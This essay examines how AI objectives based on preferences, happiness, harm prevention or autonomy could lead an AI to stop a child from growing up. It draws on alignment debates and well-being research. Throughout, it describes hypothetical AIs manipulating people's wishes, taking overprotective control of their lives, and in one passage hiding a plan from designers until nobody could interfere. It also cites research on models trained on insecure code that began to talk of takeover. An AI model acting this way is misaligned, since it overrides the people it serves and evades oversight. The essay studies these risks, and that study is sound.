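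The closest parallel to the child comes from a version of the video game *Overcooked* that Carroll and colleagues describe, in which a robot helps a person make soup. The person can carry onions to the pot or plates to the counter, and she comes to enjoy whichever job she does. Suppose that at first she likes carrying only plates. While crossing the kitchen, she sees that she could easily help the team by dropping an onion into the pot on her way back. But a single onion would shift half of her liking from plates to onions. A robot that goes by her initial wishes therefore has a reason to block her way, so that she never comes to like onions. A robot that goes by whatever she wishes at the time has a reason to block the plates instead, until she gives up and learns to like onions. Each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so she can get more enjoyment if she likes carrying onions.

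An AI that stays loyal to someone's original wishes can even push that person away from them. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition urges him to become one. He finds he hates the life, but the AI keeps urging him on because the original Derek would have approved. A child who dreams of being a ballerina could suffer similarly if an AI held her to that dream as an adult.

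With myopic reward, the AI counts only the next step. The first year scores 0.95 whatever it decides, so it has no reason to hold the girl back or to protect her growth. With privileged reward, the designers choose one set of wishes and apply it throughout. An AI following a child's wishes would hold her back, and one following an adult's would let her grow, so the designers have decided whether she grows up before the AI begins. Extrapolated volition is a kind of privileged reward too, but it relies on wishes that perhaps nobody will ever have.

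The remaining three notions protect the girl, but they limit what the AI can do for her. Natural shifts reward depends on the inaction baseline, the world without the AI. If she would have grown up with no interest in books, the AI gets no credit for the pleasure she takes in them after it teaches her to love reading. This notion doesn't entirely prevent manipulation, because the AI would still push Derek into poetry. Constrained real-time reward adds a ban on changing how a person's wishes develop, which would rule out good teachers as well as bad ones.

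ParetoUD is short for a Pareto-efficient policy that is unambiguously desirable. The AI may act only if every possible version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no AI. Among the plans that pass this test, it must choose one that can't be improved for some versions without being made worse for others. The adult the girl could become would veto a prolonged childhood if she rated an ordinary life more highly. But the child has a veto too, so the AI can't send her to school if she would hate it enough to rate the whole decade below one without the AI. ParetoUD does sometimes allow an AI to act. In one of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to be a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher agree that staying stuck would be worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

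Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight notions either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and they suggest that the problem of changing preferences may have no straightforward solution. Their evidence is a set of toy examples for which they chose the ratings and judged which results were acceptable. The examples show that every notion can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice, and somebody may yet find a better one. However, the examples assume that the AI knows exactly what each version of a person wants and how those wishes will change, whereas a real system would have to estimate both. Carroll and colleagues are somewhat reassured that people usually manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of whose wishes count.

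Developers rarely choose among these rules on purpose, but their training methods can have the same effect as choosing one. Carroll and colleagues argue, under many simplifying assumptions, that recommender systems trained on long-run engagement come closest to real-time reward. A system that learns someone's preferences once and then optimises them comes closest to initial reward. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which studies changing values across whole populations, similarly criticises personalised assistants for aiming at the preferences they currently infer and so failing to allow for later changes in the user or in society.

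### Two kinds of false niceness

The same two errors came up in an exchange under *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, a forum post by Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology. Sotala argues that kindness may be fairly easy to build into an AI. He thinks people get along by constantly simulating one another, which is how two people carrying a table can tell without speaking who should take which end. Kindness requires only that they also value the outcomes the simulated person would want. Sotala has no interest in ball-jointed dolls, for example, but he is pleased when a friend who collects them finds a new one, and he would want to know if she lost interest. An AI has to simulate people to follow their instructions well, so it may already have most of what kindness requires.

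One reader agreed that this might work for an AI of roughly human ability, but worried about a much more powerful one. The reader described two forms of false niceness that look real in a weak agent. An agent with "present pseudo-niceness" tries to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible at each moment, whatever those preferences have become. If it were powerful, it could make people easier to satisfy, perhaps by teaching them to value suffering for the glory of their overlord. An agent with "future pseudo-niceness" tries to satisfy, as fully as possible in the future, the preferences that people have at the start, and so locks in those preferences, with all their faults.

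These are other names for real-time reward and initial reward. The reader linked lock-in only to initial reward, but the girl's ten years show that real-time reward can also lead to it if the wishes a person already has are the easiest to satisfy.

Sotala accepted that true niceness was neither of these. He suggested that it would maximise people's preferences while recognising that they often want those preferences to keep evolving, and want to resolve painful contradictions among them. This describes many adults well. Someone who hopes to become more patient, or to learn to enjoy opera, would not want an AI to preserve her present tastes.

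Whether such a wish protects anyone depends on how the AI treats it. Suppose the girl wants to grow up, and her disappointment lowers the AI's score each year it stops her. If the AI adds this wish to the others, growing up scores higher under real-time reward only when her disappointment lowers the score by more than 0.35 points a year. Under initial reward, the threshold is 0.75. The AI holds her back if the reduction is below the threshold, even though she has asked it not to. If the reduction is larger, the AI might prefer to remove the wish.

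Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an AI acts against the preferences of every version of a person in this way. In one cognitive state he rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and in the other he rates them at 25 and 20. He prefers inaction in both states, but influence keeps him in the one where all his ratings are higher. An AI that adds up his real-time rewards and maximises the total therefore influences him at every step except the last. Adding the rewards up treats a point from one version of him as equal to a point from the other, an assumption that Carroll and colleagues regard as contested.

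A person's wish to keep evolving would protect them better if it limited what the AI could do, rather than adding to the reward the AI maximises. The DR-MDP can't express such a wish directly, because its reward functions cover the AI's actions and the state of the world, but not changes from one set of wishes to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it to cover these changes.

An infant has no wish to keep evolving, so Sotala's amendment doesn't change the AI's score. Crediting her with an adult's wish to do so would assume, as with Soares's baby, that she should become an adult. Sotala's post mentions a possible way round this. People sometimes override a young child's preferences because they assume her future self will be grateful. That works for parents, because the child will become an adult whatever they do. But an AI that can prevent growth also chooses which future self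 to consult, and one it has kept from growing up will be content too. Sotala also notes that many such considerations seem to depend on culture and have no objective answers.

The AI could instead satisfy the wishes a person would have had without it. This approach protected the girl in the ten-year example, but it has the same problem as the inaction baseline, because an infant whose only carer is the AI would not survive without it and so would have no later wishes to satisfy.

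Another idea is to stop rewarding an AI for creating wishes that are easy to satisfy. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post on whether replacing people's desires would be good for them, discusses "preference-affecting" views, on which it is good to satisfy a preference someone already has but neutral to create a new one and satisfy it. An AI that held such a view would gain nothing by teaching people to love their overlord. But it would also gain nothing by letting an infant develop an adult's wishes, however well it could satisfy them, whereas satisfying her existing wish for milk would count in full. The view may therefore defend well against manipulation, but it doesn't protect the infant from lock-in.

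Sotala's second argument doesn't depend on what the infant wants. He imagines the kindest and wisest person the reader knows becoming superintelligent, without the drives that lead people to abuse power, and thinks it at least plausible that this person would stay truly nice to everyone. Such a person would surely let the infant grow up, but only because they already believed that babies should grow up. An AI could learn to satisfy wishes without acquiring that belief.

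## Why might maximising happiness or preventing harm favour permanent childhood?

An AI could also judge people's welfare by how they feel, or by what might hurt them, and ignore what they wish for. Whether it would then keep a child from growing up depends partly on whether children are happier and safer than adults.

### Seventy years at nine

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a girl's happiness at nine is 8 points out of 10, and that it would fall by 0.03 points a year if she grew up, too little to notice from one birthday to the next. Over seventy years, her yearly score would fall to 5.93 and her total would be about 488 points. If an AI kept her at nine and she scored 8 every year, the total would be 560. An AI that maximises total happiness would therefore keep her at nine, for a gain of about 72 points. A slower decline would shrink the gain, but the AI would still keep her at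 nine as long as stopping her growth didn't reduce happiness in some other way.

Studies that follow the same people over time can help show whether happiness falls after childhood. *The Development of Subjective Well-Being Across the Lifespan* (Buecker, Luhmann and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of such studies, covering 443 samples and 460,902 people from the age of nine upwards. It divides well-being into three parts: positive affect (how often and how strongly people have good feelings such as joy and interest), negative affect (the same for fear, anger and sadness) and life satisfaction (a person's judgement of her life as a whole).

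The three change differently with age. Buecker and colleagues give the changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the people in a sample differ from one another. Positive affect falls almost continuously between the ages of nine and 94, by 1.71 in total. Life satisfaction falls by 0.56 between nine and sixteen, rises by only 0.16 up to seventy and then falls again, so it never returns to its level at nine. Negative affect fluctuates slightly until 22, falls by 0.92 by sixty and then rises again. An AI that maximised good feelings or satisfaction would keep the girl at nine, the youngest age in the data. One that only minimised bad feelings would let her grow up and then keep her at sixty.

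These curves are less certain than they look. To draw them, the researchers estimated the yearly change in twelve age groups for each measure and added the estimates together. Only three of the 36 estimates have a 95 per cent confidence interval that excludes zero, which means the other 33 are reasonably compatible with no change. Two of the three are falls in life satisfaction between the ages of nine and fourteen, and the other is a fall in negative affect during the thirties. Positive affect has the steepest curve, and eleven of its twelve estimates are declines, but all twelve intervals include zero. Most of the samples also came from Europe and North America.

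An earlier analysis found a different pattern for good feelings. Bastarache, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Trajectories of Positive and Negative Affect*, fitted the same models to 11 samples that had followed 74,076 people between the ages of 11 and 106. Positive affect peaked in the mid-to-late fifties, and negative affect was lowest in the late sixties. An AI that relied on these results would have no reason to stop anyone's development at age nine.

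The pattern of wellbeing by age can also change within a generation. Blanchflower, Bryson and Xu (2025), in *The declining mental health of the young*, counted Americans as in despair if they reported poor mental health on each of the past thirty days. Between 2009 and 2023–24, the share rose from 5.6 to 9.3 per cent among women under 25 and from 3.0 to 6.6 per cent among men of the same age, but hardly changed among people aged 45 to 70. Despair used to peak in middle age and now falls steadily with age. In surveys from 44 countries between 2020 and 2025, 13.7 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 were in distress, compared with 0.9 per cent of those aged 65 to 74.

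These surveys leave out children, so they can't show whether a nine-year-old is better off than a thirty-year-old. They also compare people of different ages rather than following the same people through life. They do suggest that a girl growing up now would soon reach what has become the hardest part of adult life. An AI that picked the adult age with the least despair would have picked the youngest adults in 2009 and would pick the oldest today.

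| Measure | Ages covered | Best age |
|---|---|---|
| Positive affect, Buecker and colleagues | 9 to 94 | 9 |
| Life satisfaction, Buecker and colleagues | 9 to 96 | 9 |
| Negative affect, Buecker and colleagues | 9 to 87 | 60 |
| Positive affect, Bastarache and colleagues | 11 to 106 | Mid-to-late fifties |
| Negative affect, Bastarache and colleagues | 11 to 106 | Late sixties |
| Distress in 44 countries, Blanchflower and colleagues | 18 to 74 | 65 to 74 |

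The relationship between age and well-being also varies with the measure used and the society studied. In *The Global Flourishing Study*, which covers 22 countries, an index of flourishing is roughly level between ages 18 and 49 and then rises. But *Subjective well-being across the life course among non-industrialized populations* finds that well-being is more often lower after midlife among rural people who live largely by subsistence. It also finds that age explains little of the variation in happiness, so an AI that chose one best age for everyone would be wrong about many people.

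### What nobody has measured

Even if researchers agreed on how happiness changes with age, they would not know how a girl would feel after being nine for decades. Every nine-year-old in their data was nine for one year, mostly among friends who were growing up too, and could expect to turn ten. Part of the pleasure of being nine may come from doing things for the first time or getting better at them, and neither would be easy to keep up for seventy years.

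Buecker and colleagues mention two possible reasons why feelings become less intense with age: the body changes, and older people have got used to emotional events after living through so many. Stopping the girl's growth might prevent the bodily changes, but she would still get used to emotional events. In the invented example, staying nine scores higher only if her happiness falls by less than 0.03 points a year. If it fell by 0.05, seventy years at nine would total about 439 points and the AI would let her grow up, unless it could also erase her memories of the earlier years.

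The surveys also describe adult life as it is now, without a powerful AI to help. Buecker and colleagues suggest that good feelings decline in young adulthood partly because people face demands from education, work, partners and children at once. An AI might be able to relieve many of those demands. If it could keep her adult years at 8 points, growing up would also total 560, and at 8.1 points the total would be higher than if she stayed a child. The AI would have to compare the best childhood and the best adulthood it could provide, and no survey has measured either.

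### Electrodes would score higher than childhood

A more serious objection to the example is that an AI free to alter brains would have a better option than childhood. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) used happiness as his example of a human value that a programmer might try to turn into a goal for an AI. According to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website's account of his argument, an AI that has to make people smile could paralyse their faces in a smile, and one that has to make them happy could put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and leave them on. Bostrom calls this kind of specification failure "perverse instantiation".

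The electrodes have a basis in experiments from the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner placed a wire in the part of a rat's brain involved in reward and let the rat give itself small shocks by pressing a lever. An AI with much better tools might be able to hold a person at 10 points every year. Over seventy years that totals 700 points, compared with 560 for staying nine and 488 for growing up.

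Permanent childhood would then be only the second-best outcome. The AI wouldn't need it as a step towards the best one either, since an electrode would presumably work as well in a forty-year-old woman as in a nine-year-old girl. The AI could let the girl's body grow, but she would still learn nothing and do nothing.

So a happiness maximiser would choose permanent childhood only if something confined it to ordinary human states. Designers might do this on purpose, to rule out bliss from electrodes, by counting only feelings of a kind and strength that people have without an implant. If they instead banned all direct interference with the brain, they would probably also prevent the AI from keeping the girl at nine, because a child's brain changes as she grows up. The AI would keep her a child if the rule excluded artificial bliss but allowed it to stop her brain from maturing.

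Even with that rule, nine might not be the best age to choose. An AI that controlled people's circumstances could repeat the best ordinary day from any age, like the superintelligence with no preference for novelty, and that might be the day a woman of 25 falls in love. A happiness objective could therefore produce a literal permanent childhood, but only under rather particular restrictions. Its other possible results would also stop the girl's development, although not always at nine.

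### Keeping her safe

An AI that aims to prevent harm could favour permanent childhood because children are safer than adults, even if they aren't happier. The evidence that children are safer is also much clearer than the evidence that they are happier. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives provisional death rates for 2025. That year, 14.0 in every 100,000 children aged 5 to 14 died, compared with 61.6 at ages 15 to 24 and 111.1 at ages 25 to 34, and the rate kept rising with age. Our World in Data's *How does the risk of death change as we age* uses American data for 2018 to 2021 and puts the safest age at eight. It attributes the rise during adolescence mainly to causes such as accidents, violence, overdoses and suicide.

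Some of this danger comes with independence. According to the CDC's *Leading Mechanisms of Unintentional Injury Death Among Youth Ages 10–19 Years* (2026), Americans aged 15 to 19 die in road traffic at six times the rate of those aged 10 to 14. The brief links the rise in fatal injuries during these years to spending time with friends, working and driving. Adult life also brings harms that are less often fatal, such as difficult births, lost jobs and heartbreak.

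Small yearly risks add up over a long life. Econlib's *How Long Would Peter Pan Live?* calculates that a person who for ever kept the 2005 death rate of American children aged 5 to 14 would live for 6,135 years on average. At the 2025 rate, the average would be about 7,100 years. With the death rate of people aged 25 to 34, it would be only 900. Dickinson (2007), in *If You Never Aged, How Long Would You Live?*, gets 10,000 years from a similar calculation that uses only a nine-year-old's risk of a fatal accident. She adds that "avoiding work and driving would probably help" to keep everyone's risk that low.

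These lifespans also affect the happiness objective. At 8 points a year, 7,100 years of childhood would be worth 56,800 points, while 900 years of adulthood would be worth only 9,000 even if every year scored 10. If an AI could halt ageing but could not make adult life safer, the length of the girl's life would affect its total far more than the slow decline in her happiness.

Suppose designers try to prevent harm by capping the yearly death rate of every age group at 20 per 100,000. In the figures for 2025, only children aged 5 to 14 meet that cap. Those aged 1 to 4 are slightly over it at 23.7, and babies are far over it at 532.5. An AI that couldn't lower these rates in any other way would have to keep every child from reaching fifteen, and it would also have a reason to prevent births. It could not weigh the good things in adult life against the risks, because a cap rules out every option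 that exceeds it, whatever its other benefits.

An AI that penalises each death can weigh the risk of dying against happiness, but a large penalty can still lead it to keep a child from growing up. Suppose that growing up would this time make the girl happier, by 50 points over seventy years, and that the AI has cured disease and ageing, so only accidents can kill her. If she stays a child, her yearly risk of death is 3.8 in 100,000, the CDC's rate for accidental deaths at ages 10 to 14. If she grows up, it is 18.9 in 100,000, the rate for ages 15 to 19. Over seventy years, her chance of dying is about 0.27 per cent as a child and 1.31 per cent as an adult.

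With a penalty of 1,000 points for a death, the extra risk lowers the score for growing up by about 10 points. This is less than the 50 points she gains, so the AI lets her grow up. With a penalty of 10,000 points, the extra risk lowers the score by about 105 points, and the AI keeps her a child. The choice changes at a penalty of roughly 4,800. A designer who chose 10,000 would probably mean to express that a child's death is terrible, and might never realise that the penalty also ruled out growing up. If the objective put preventing death above everything else, the AI would keep her a child even if growing up added only a tiny risk.

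An objective that counts only harm also leaves out the good things that often come with it. Suppose a marriage brings a woman 200 points of happiness, and she loses 40 to grief when it ends. A harm-only objective counts the marriage as a loss of 40, so a life without love scores higher than a life with love and heartbreak. An AI with this objective could prevent the loss by keeping her too young to fall in love.

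A very capable AI might be able to make adulthood safer instead of preventing it. It could drive every car and do all the dangerous work, which would bring the risks of adult life closer to those of childhood. But if it kept trying to reduce harm, adults might end up living like children, as in "With Folded Hands", and the AI would not need to stop anyone's body from growing. An AI that minimised harm might even prefer permanent sedation, because it prevents heartbreak more reliably than permanent childhood does. A capped goal is safer in this respect, because the AI gains nothing by reducing harm further once it has reached the cap.

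### Adding autonomy to the score

The objectives so far give no weight to autonomy, meaning a person's freedom to run her own life. An obvious repair is to add it as one more term:

total score = happiness + *w* × autonomy

Here *w* is the weight of autonomy relative to happiness. Suppose that autonomy in any year is the share of important decisions about her life that the girl makes herself. The share is 0.2 if she stays nine, and averages 0.8 over the seventy years if she grows up. Growing up then gives her 42 more points of autonomy but 72 fewer points of happiness, so the AI lets her grow up if *w* is above about 1.7. A designer might set *w* at 2 and consider the problem solved.

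Now suppose the AI gets better at entertaining children and raises a year at nine from 8 points to 9. Staying nine is now worth 630 points of happiness, and *w* would have to be above about 3.4 for the girl to grow up. With *w* still at 2, the AI that used to let her grow up now keeps her a child. The weight has to be large enough to outweigh every improvement the AI might make to childhood, including ones that nobody has thought of. But if the weight is very large, the AI might let a six-year-old refuse an operation that would save her life, because letting her decide would add more to its score than her death would subtract.

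Autonomy is hard to define too. If it were the share of her decisions that a child makes herself, the AI could fill her day with choices between cups and bedtime stories, and let her make every one. Counting only important decisions would require somebody to say which ones are important. If autonomy were the share of her wishes that come true, a child with simple wishes might score higher than an adult. If it were a feeling of being in control, the AI could produce the feeling without giving her any control. Bostrom notes when introducing his example of happiness that similar issues would arise for a programmer who was interested in freedom or self-development.

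A better definition might give weight to abilities that people gain as they mature, such as judging advice, living with the consequences of a choice and changing a plan that has failed. If that weight were large enough, the AI would have a reason to let the girl grow up. But to write that definition, the designers would have to work out much of what growing up consists of, and then decide how much happiness and safety to give up for it.

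## Would a very capable AI not know better?

Designers might not need to define growing up if the AI could work out for itself what people want. To stop a girl's growth, it would have to know a great deal about hormones, brains and families. Parents' hopes are much easier to learn about than hormones, because parents do things like mark heights on door frames and save for university. An AI that understood people well enough to take control of their lives could predict that a couple would be horrified to find their daughter still nine after twenty years. It could also tell that whoever put "welfare" in its objective had not meant this. The thought experiment therefore seems to assume an AI that is very capable in every other way but cannot understand a simple request.

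Richard Loosemore made this objection forcefully in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He was attacking stories in which an AI meant to make people happy forces everyone onto a drip that feeds dopamine to the brain. A longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, took examples from the psychologist Gary Marcus and from Soares's own institute. Loosemore called all such stories logically incoherent. He argued that an AI that confused pleasing people with drugging them would get much else wrong too, such as which end of a weapon to point at an enemy, and would never become powerful. If somebody did build such a system, he expected it to notice the fault in its own design at once.

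### Understanding a wish and acting on it

People who worry about such systems usually reply that the AI would understand the request but still act the same way. An optimiser uses its knowledge to predict the results of each action and its objective to score them. Learning more improves the predictions but doesn't change the objective. In the seventy-year example, keeping the girl at nine scored 560 and letting her grow up scored 488. If the AI learns that her parents would grieve, the scores change only as far as the objective counts their grief. If it learns that the designers never intended any of this, the scores don't change at all, because the objective doesn't include their intentions. Knowing that might, however, lead the AI to hide its plan until nobody could interfere.

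This also answers Loosemore's point about the weapon. An AI that held a weapon the wrong way round would fail at its own task, so it would have good reason to correct the mistake. But an AI could ignore its designers' intentions without failing at anything it was trying to do, so its power would not be evidence that it shared those intentions. Similarly, humans evolved a sex drive because sex led to children, but people who learn this don't feel obliged to stop using contraception.

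Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that resets time until events fit a description its user gives. The user wants to get an elderly mother out of a burning building. As a safeguard, the device has a Regret Button, and it resets almost every future in which the user presses the button. When the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills the user before they can press it. That future scores well because nobody pressed the button. Critics later took the essay as a prediction that machines would struggle to learn common sense, which language models have since learned. In a note of May 2024, Yudkowsky replied that the argument was about what an AI wants and didn't depend on what it can understand.

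Designers could try giving the AI the goal of doing what they mean. But they would have to build in that goal while the AI was still too limited to understand it, and they couldn't ask the finished superintelligence how to do it. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such a goal is possible in principle, and that it would spare designers the hopeless job of listing every human desire with its proper weight. The goal would still have to pick out the right idea of "humanity" and of what people are trying to do, or would try to do if they were wiser. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is out of reach with current methods, which grow an AI through training instead of building it piece by piece. Even a well-made goal of this kind would face the problem in Soares's example of a baby, who isn't trying to become an adult.

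### What training on human writing could add

The usual reply, that an AI could understand what people want without caring about it, dates from when people imagined programmers writing an AI's goal in code. Developers now train a language model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and then adjust it according to how people judge its answers. Nobody has to define a child for such a system, because it learns from the text what children are, including that they grow up. Some critics therefore say that the distinction between understanding and caring matters much less now, since today's assistants both predict what people mean by an instruction and mostly carry it out as meant.

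The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) develops this point in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares that he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic. Natural selection could not have made humans care directly about spreading their genes, because for most of history they had no concept of it. An AI picks up concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in training, so later training can attach its motives to them. Carlsmith accepts that an AI could have these concepts without caring about them, but thinks that having them early makes caring more likely. He also complains that pessimists count an AI's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count its good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. This complaint seems fair, although the good behaviour comes from systems that can't yet do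 most of the things people worry about.

Research gives some support to the idea that language models borrow their motives from human characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post by researchers at Anthropic, suggests that a model learns to imitate the people and characters in its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In one piece of evidence, models trained to slip security flaws into code also began to talk about harming people and taking over the world. The same training did not have this effect when users in the training examples openly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by the sort of character who would write such code. Someone who adds the flaws secretly is probably malicious, while someone who adds them on request is just being obliging. As further evidence, researchers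 can make the Assistant secretive or sarcastic by artificially activating the internal patterns that represent those traits in human characters.

If this account is right, an assistant based on the parents, teachers and nurses in human writing would take it for granted that babies grow up. But human writing also contains bad examples. When Anthropic's researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about AI takeover. Williamson's humanoids are presumably in the training text too. The results on insecure code suggest another way the wrong character could emerge. If developers rewarded an assistant for many small acts of overprotection, they might get an overprotective character that protected people in ways nobody had rewarded. This is an extrapolation from results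 on other kinds of behaviour.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they leave open whether the underlying model might have aims apart from those of the character it plays. Their evidence also applies only to systems built from language models. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers a hypothetical AI that works more like a human brain, and says that what code would give such a system good motives towards others is an unsolved problem. Designers of such an AI could not count on it to learn the ordinary idea of childhood from books.

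### How much does a little kindness help?

Even if an AI came to care about people, it probably wouldn't care about them in quite the way people care about each other. The dispute between Soares and Christiano in 2023 was largely about how much that would matter. Christiano objected to the confident claim that an AI in charge would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms. He still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, and thought humanity should try hard to avoid one.

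Christiano began with the only intelligent species anyone has observed. Humans care a little about weaker creatures such as cows, including whether cows get what they want. He guessed that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on the wishes of whatever weak creatures existed. Soares and Yudkowsky, as he understood them, were about 90 per cent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He saw no good reason for such a large difference between humans and AI. An AI with many different preferences has many chances to end up with a kind one. A very small amount of kindness takes almost no resources, so training would hardly select against it. Developers also train AI systems to imitate humans, who are often kind, and reward the systems for at least seeming kind.

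Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped humans when they were not yet very intelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, and this continued training could eventually remove any kindness the AI had. He thought this would happen only if kindness were a disadvantage during training.

Soares accepted that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way, the people alive today might well have an enjoyable future. But he thought there were a great many ways to care about weaker beings and that few of them would go well. An AI could probably work out which way humans would endorse, he said, but would have no particular reason to choose it. He also doubted that humans were kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in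 the world, but not if the same money could help the fish develop into beings who understood friendship. He thought humans would want a say in what the fish became, as they would with the young aliens.

Christiano replied that ordinary kindness includes a simple safeguard, which is to try something else if the creatures you are trying to help really dislike what you propose. Some utilitarians might go ahead with a plan that those creatures regarded as no better than murder, but he thought most people would ask them, hear that they didn't want it, and stop. Respecting someone's wishes usually also means respecting their independence. A helper who respected people's wishes could avoid disaster without working out anyone's extrapolated volition.

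Soares worried more about help that people accept one step at a time than about help they hate. Creatures whose preferences aren't very consistent may endorse each step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. Suppose a mother lets an AI watch over her son while he sleeps. It does this well, so she lets it walk him to school, then choose his friends, then settle his quarrels. Each change makes the family calmer and nobody objects, but at thirty he has never handled a difficulty on his own. She might have refused on the first night if she had foreseen this, but asking her at every step would not have prevented it, because she would have agreed every time.

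Soares also feared that a helper could ruin people by giving them power before they were wise enough to use it. He pointed out that teenagers often hold foolish philosophies, and that some would commit themselves to one permanently if they could. An AI could therefore also stop a young person's development by doing exactly what they asked.

The exchange shifted Soares's view somewhat. He had expected an AI without human values to kill everyone. He now gave more weight to the possibility that it would keep existing humans and warp them in a direction it preferred, and thought the argument plausibly supported a chance of at least one in a thousand. He didn't say where his view would settle. This shift makes outcomes like the frozen child a little more likely in his view, because an AI can only stop people from growing up if they are alive.

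### A baby has no opinion about growing up

Christiano's safeguard relies on beneficiaries who can object. When he imagined humans helping a weaker species, he gave it preferences about as coherent as human ones and the ability to communicate clearly. A baby has neither, and her reactions are also misleading, because she screams when vaccinated but would not complain about staying ten months old. An AI that stopped whenever its help was unwelcome would skip the vaccination and could keep her a baby for ever.

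Usually, though, somebody can speak for her. Almost all parents would refuse at once if an AI asked to stop their daughter from growing, and an AI with ordinary human kindness would ask them, so much of Christiano's answer still holds. The problem remains when the AI is her only carer, when her parents are as frightened as Williamson's mother was, or when the AI has already influenced what they will say. An older child can answer for herself, but a contented nine-year-old might say she never wants to be ten.

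Asking the parents also assumes the AI has learned that parents speak for both the baby and the woman she could become. Soares would probably count this as another human habit that an AI might not share. So the baby example weakens Christiano's answer, especially for a system that learned only to avoid complaints. But it hardly affects his original argument, which was about whether an AI would kill everyone. If an AI cared for people well enough to keep them alive and comfortable, but stopped their children from growing up, Christiano would have been right about extinction.

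### Would kindness survive a great deal of thought?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, thought an AI of roughly human ability might plausibly care about the beings around it in something like the human way, although it more likely wouldn't. He did not expect this care to last once the AI became much more powerful and had thought about it for much longer. "Existing", "weak", "agent" and "preference" are rough ideas that work well enough in everyday life, and a better understanding of the world might replace any of them. He compared this to the change in how people think about gods. Somebody from an earlier age might be shocked that people now do nothing for the spirits that make the crops grow, but people stopped because they no longer think of the world in those terms, not because they became crueller.

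Similarly, an AI might start out caring about a particular girl and come to care instead about an idealised child who better matched its concept of a human. It could then neglect her, or remake her to match that ideal. Habryka thought that he too, after enough reflection, might give no special consideration to the beings who happened to be alive in 2022. He expected to endorse his own conclusions, but probably not those of an AI, or even those of many other people.

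Christiano replied that this was a prediction about what humans would do if they thought for a long time. He didn't believe that they would give up 99 per cent of their kindness towards existing creatures, and he suspected that most people would be sceptical of anyone who said so. Others in the discussion argued that a kind person isn't trying to be as kind as possible, and that an AI that foresaw its concern turning into something horrifying would steer its thinking away from that result. This could protect the girl if the AI found the result horrifying in advance, but not if each revision of its ideas seemed like an improvement. The AI would then be in the same position as the mother who agreed to every step. None of these arguments rests on evidence about minds that have reflected for so long, because there are none to study.

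### The many ways to care a little

In If Anyone Builds It (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares return to the subject with their AI that prefers "free people getting what they want". They suppose that it spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on that preference. In some of the futures they describe, the AI governs by the values of the 2020s or edits the humans it keeps. Several others have little to do with halting development. The AI might separate people so that they can't kill one another and then grant their wishes, until all but the most cautious have ruined their own minds. It might run everyone as software to save matter, and the first people to master their new surroundings might rule the rest until the stars die out. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.

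Like the repeated day, these examples are illustrations. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up such a preference from its surroundings. If a young AI did, they mostly wouldn't expect the preference to survive once the AI began to reflect on and change itself. If the future did start to go this way, they would expect it to become much stranger. In a comment that Carlsmith cites, Yudkowsky says that current technology isn't good enough to produce a near miss, such as an AI that values love and happiness but not music or freedom. On that view, the frozen child is too hopeful as a forecast, because most of the AI's goal would have to come out right.

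They think people overlook these futures because they normally deal with other humans, who share most of their values, as the babysitter did. The list shows how much the phrase leaves open, but not how likely each version is, because that depends on how an AI comes to have one version rather than another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are a hundred ways to care about people and only one leads to a good result. If all are equally likely, the chance of a good result is 1 per cent. If training on human examples makes the good one fifty times as likely as each of the others, the chance is about 34 per cent. Soares would presumably reject the second assumption, while Christiano's argument depends on something like it.

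### How exact do the motives have to be?

Carlsmith accepts much of the pessimists' case. He thinks it plausible that AI systems built with current methods will have strange motives, and he grants that if an AI pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could, the resulting world would have almost no value for humans. But he doesn't want anyone to build an AI like that. He would prefer one that follows instructions safely and turns down any chance to seize power or resist correction, and he thinks its motives wouldn't need to be as exact.

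Carlsmith compares sorting photographs of cats from other photographs with producing the most cat-like image possible. A system can sort the photographs quite reliably even if its idea of a cat differs somewhat from ours. Small errors matter far more when it produces an image, because it searches for whatever its own idea of a cat rates highest. Carlsmith thinks an AI's honesty could work like the sorting task. For example, an AI might value "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training and differs from it only in odd cases. If the AI uses schmonesty to reject dishonest actions, it may still behave well in the situations that matter.

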